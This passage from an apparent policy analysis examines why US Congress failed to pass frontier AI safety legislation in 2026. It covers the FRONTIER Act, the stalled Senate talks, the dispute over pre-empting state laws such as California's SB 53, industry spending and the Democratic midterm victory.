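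One day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. OpenAI was the talks' strongest supporter. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups worried that the bill would let the industry police itself. Klobuchar said that any agreement had to require developers to test their models with government experts.

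By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz said any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress, and added, "I'm frustrated by that" (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). The following week Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, released her own principles, which include a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

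| Proposal | Main sponsors | Date | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Obernolte, Franklin and Houchin (Republicans); Trahan, Peters and Subramanyam (Democrats) | Draft released June 4, 2026 | Safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | The same six | Introduced July 23, 2026 | In two House committees in September, with no votes; Trahan was revising it in December |
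| Senate Commerce bill | Thune and Cruz (Republicans); Klobuchar (Democrat) | Under negotiation from July to September 2026 | Talks at a standstill by September 29 |

### How far the joint program has come

Nothing Buchanan and Ball asked for in May had become law by December 8, though the administration had acted on chips and obtained promises from companies on audits.

| Request | Congress | Executive branch |
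|---|---|---|
| Compulsory audits of developers | Bills only | Companies promised outside audits or evaluations in the September accord, with no enforcement |
| Government oversight of the auditors | Bills only | No licensing system |
| Tighter chip export controls | Measures in the final text of the defense bill, awaiting votes | New license rules in May and November |
| A national plan for AI security | No law | A June order focused on hacking and an unpublished testing framework |

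Chip controls were much closer to becoming law than audits, partly because more people agreed on them. The chip measures could also go into the defense bill, which Congress passes nearly every year. And since states do not license exports to China, nobody had to give up a state law to get the chip measures, whereas the main audit bills all raised that problem.

### What each side wants from pre-emption

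Developers prefer one federal rulebook to 50 state ones. S&P Global (2025) reported that President Trump, Cruz and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce all supported a pause on state AI rules in 2025. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, claimed that a ten-year pause would save the federal government $600 billion. Opponents wanted to keep state protections at least until Congress passed something as good.

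In 2025 supporters of a pause on state AI regulation offered almost nothing in return. House Republicans put a ten-year pause in Trump's main budget bill, which the House passed. Cruz's Senate version used federal money to pressure states. The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025) describes fears in Texas that a state would lose federal funds if it regulated AI. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator, called the plan "federal overreach."

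Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, urged the Senate to drop the proposed moratorium on state AI regulation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supported a revised version, according to Insurance Journal's *Senate Debates Whether to Adopt Revised State AI Regulation Ban* (2025). Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worked out a five-year pause with exceptions for children's online safety and for people's images and likenesses. But Blackburn backed out and joined the Democrats on an amendment to remove the measure, Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. The Senate approved the amendment by 99 votes to 1. Republican opponents had argued that the moratorium would let deepfakes spread, endanger jobs and infringe on states' rights, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate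 strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025).

House Republican leaders tried again that November, hoping to put pre-emption in the defense bill, and Trump publicly backed them. Within weeks Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the defense bill was not the "best place" for it. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributes the defeat to a coalition of child-safety groups, AI safety advocates, Steve Bannon's wing of the right and left-wing politicians such as Bernie Sanders. The White House then ordered the Justice Department to take action against states with their own AI laws, according to *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026).

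The order did not stop Illinois from passing its audit law in July 2026, but the White House's push for a national standard may have had more effect in Republican states. In March, Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026) found that AI bills were failing to advance there. In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis wanted new rules, but the Republican speaker of the state house preferred to leave them to the federal government.

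The 2026 bills offered an exchange in which developers would accept federal audits and states would give up some of their power. Under the June draft, for example, California could no longer have required developers to publish summaries of their training data, but it could still have regulated how landlords and employers use AI. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized," with state attorneys general helping to enforce the new standards. Roll Call pointed out that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and pre-empting it.

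### The state rules Congress would replace

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. The state attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

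These laws differ less than the word "patchwork" suggests. A developer that discovered an incident on a Monday would have until Thursday to tell New York and about two weeks to tell California. It could meet both deadlines by sending both states a report by Thursday. The patchwork would become a more serious problem if states set conflicting technical standards, or if many required separate audits.

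The state laws have also changed what each side would gain or lose from a federal deal. In the summer of 2025, a moratorium would mostly have prevented future frontier safety laws. A year later, it would have overridden two existing laws and a third that Illinois was about to add. Supporters of those laws now have more to lose, so they can reasonably ask for more in return. Developers have more reason to want a single federal rule, but the state laws also give them a workable alternative if Congress does nothing.

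OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, has endorsed several California bills while asking Congress for a national standard that overrides state laws on frontier safety. If large states copy one another's laws, OpenAI gets something close to a national rule without waiting for Congress. Helping to write state laws also gives the company some influence over any federal law based on them. But similar state laws could weaken the case for federal pre-emption, since a developer that can comply with three of them has less need for a federal law to override them.

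### Testing the explanations

Congress felt enough urgency to start legislation, but not enough to settle disputes over its terms before members left to campaign. Members had been discussing extreme AI risks since at least 2024, when Mitt Romney and three other senators proposed federal oversight of the most advanced models (Sen. Reed's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*). In 2026, Mythos, the Hugging Face break-in and the warnings in September each led to new letters, bills or talks. On September 28, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

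Technology companies' money has had mixed results in Congress. Janet Haven, who runs the research group Data & Society, argues that both parties have long given in to the industry's money, access and warnings about the economy (Haven (2026), in *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can't Repeat Congress's Tech Governance Failures*). Nvidia's success in removing a chip measure from the 2025 defense bill fits her account, but the industry lost on one of its main requests in the 99–1 vote.

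Campaign spending could still have frightened individual members out of sponsoring AI laws. Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports the AI industry, planned to spend many millions of dollars against Alex Bores, according to a CNBC report cited in *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Bores, a New York legislator, wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. A super PAC can raise unlimited money if it does not coordinate with candidates.

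But in November the group lost its only competitive race, in South Carolina, while super PACs that favor AI safety won widely, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026). *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes a column by Casey Newton, says that pro-AI super PACs and Elon Musk got almost nothing for their money. Musk alone spent nearly half a billion dollars, though he had many political aims besides AI. The spending may still have affected Congress by leading members to avoid the subject of AI for months before the election.

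The companies' disagreements with one another may have mattered more than their spending. In September OpenAI supported the Senate talks while Anthropic doubted them, so a senator who wanted the industry's approval could not get it from both companies.

Divisions within the parties explain much more of the record. Pre-emption split Cruz from Republican governors and Blackburn, and Trahan from other House Democrats, although she was offering audits in exchange. Klobuchar negotiated with Cruz while Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, prepared her own framework. A few holdouts can stop a measure that needs to go into a larger bill. In 2024, a measure to put the AI Safety Institute into law had support from both parties and from industry, but Cruz helped keep it out of must-pass legislation, according to Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024). By 2026 he chaired the committee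 and could decide when it would vote.

Trump's opposition also mattered, but its effect is harder to measure because no frontier AI bill reached his desk. During the summer, Cruz and Blackburn met him about a package on children's safety and copyright. IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* reports that he did not give a final endorsement, and that Cruz probably needed the administration's approval before bringing it to his committee. A president can stop a bill this way without threatening a veto. In the House, Speaker Mike Johnson preferred a "partnership" with AI companies.

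In May 2025, however, Trump signed an AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. In June 2026, it was the only enacted law on the selective list in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). Cruz sponsored the Senate version. The act addressed a harm that was easy to describe, and Congress did not have to decide how companies should build AI models.

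Frontier safety competed with other concerns for Congress's time. In April Cruz and the Hawaii Democrat Brian Schatz proposed the CHATBOT Act, which would give parents more control over how their children use chatbots (Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026)). Blackburn wanted protections for children and artists, and members of both parties worried about electricity bills. Cruz's canceled markup is direct evidence that these priorities took time from frontier safety. Still, he returned to frontier safety in September, and the talks then failed over the bill's terms.

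Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to avoid the larger disputes. In mid-September he planned to ask the Senate to pass a bill requiring AI companies to have a kill switch under their own control. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably in the lame-duck session too.

Disagreement over pre-emption and testing is the explanation that best fits the record. It appeared in both chambers and continued after Mythos had persuaded many members that the danger was real. Buchanan and Ball's article did not say what should happen to state laws or to a developer that fails an audit, so it offered little help with the hardest parts of the negotiation, even to members who accepted all of it.

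### What the Democratic victory changes

Democrats won both the House and the Senate on November 3. They flipped at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, according to an Associated Press report cited in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026) points out that Democrats will control the committees from January 3, 2027, which will let them schedule markups and subpoena company documents. The FRONTIER Act and the kill switch bill will both lapse that day unless Congress passes them first.

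Trahan says the results show that voters want rules for AI. She points to more than 40 local ballot measures on data centers, in which voters chose limits in all but one. Those votes are good evidence of opposition to data centers, which can raise electricity bills and use a lot of water, but much weaker evidence of support for audits of safety claims. Hashim, who also expects stronger legislation, thinks AI decided few votes outside certain local races and the ballot measures.

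Trahan now wants a stronger bill than the one she introduced in July. Her revised version would place independent evaluators inside the largest developers and make companies report near misses as well as serious incidents. It would also let the government order specific fixes, or pause a model if its developer did not adequately reduce a catastrophic risk. The revision would go well beyond the audits proposed in the joint article, and she might lose the support of some Republicans who backed the first version.

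Hashim predicted that Congress would pass an even stricter law in the first months of 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval for the most powerful models and narrower pre-emption of state laws. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith et al., 2026) is more cautious, saying that the elections could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

Companies had prepared for the change. According to *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), OpenAI had been collecting policy proposals since August and planned to start promoting them during the lame-duck session. It wanted mandatory safeguards for the most powerful systems, which Lehane called "speed limits," and a more aggressive campaign in Congress. It also planned to propose state laws that would give residents a say in how companies build data centers and what their communities get in return.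 Meta was trying to improve its relations with Democrats. Haven expects the industry to spend heavily to win the party back, and that spending would test her argument better than the years when Republicans controlled Congress.

Trump could still veto any bill Congress passes, and the Cato Institute expected him to veto heavy regulation. Hashim thinks Trump might sign a strong bill, because he hates losing and may blame the advisers who steered him toward the industry. There will be little evidence for either prediction until Congress sends him a bill.

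As the results came in, Hashim wrote that Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. They would then need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes needed to end debate on most bills. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives if everyone votes. Democrats could also put AI rules into a spending or defense bill that Trump would find hard to veto. They would first have to agree among themselves on how much power to leave to the states.
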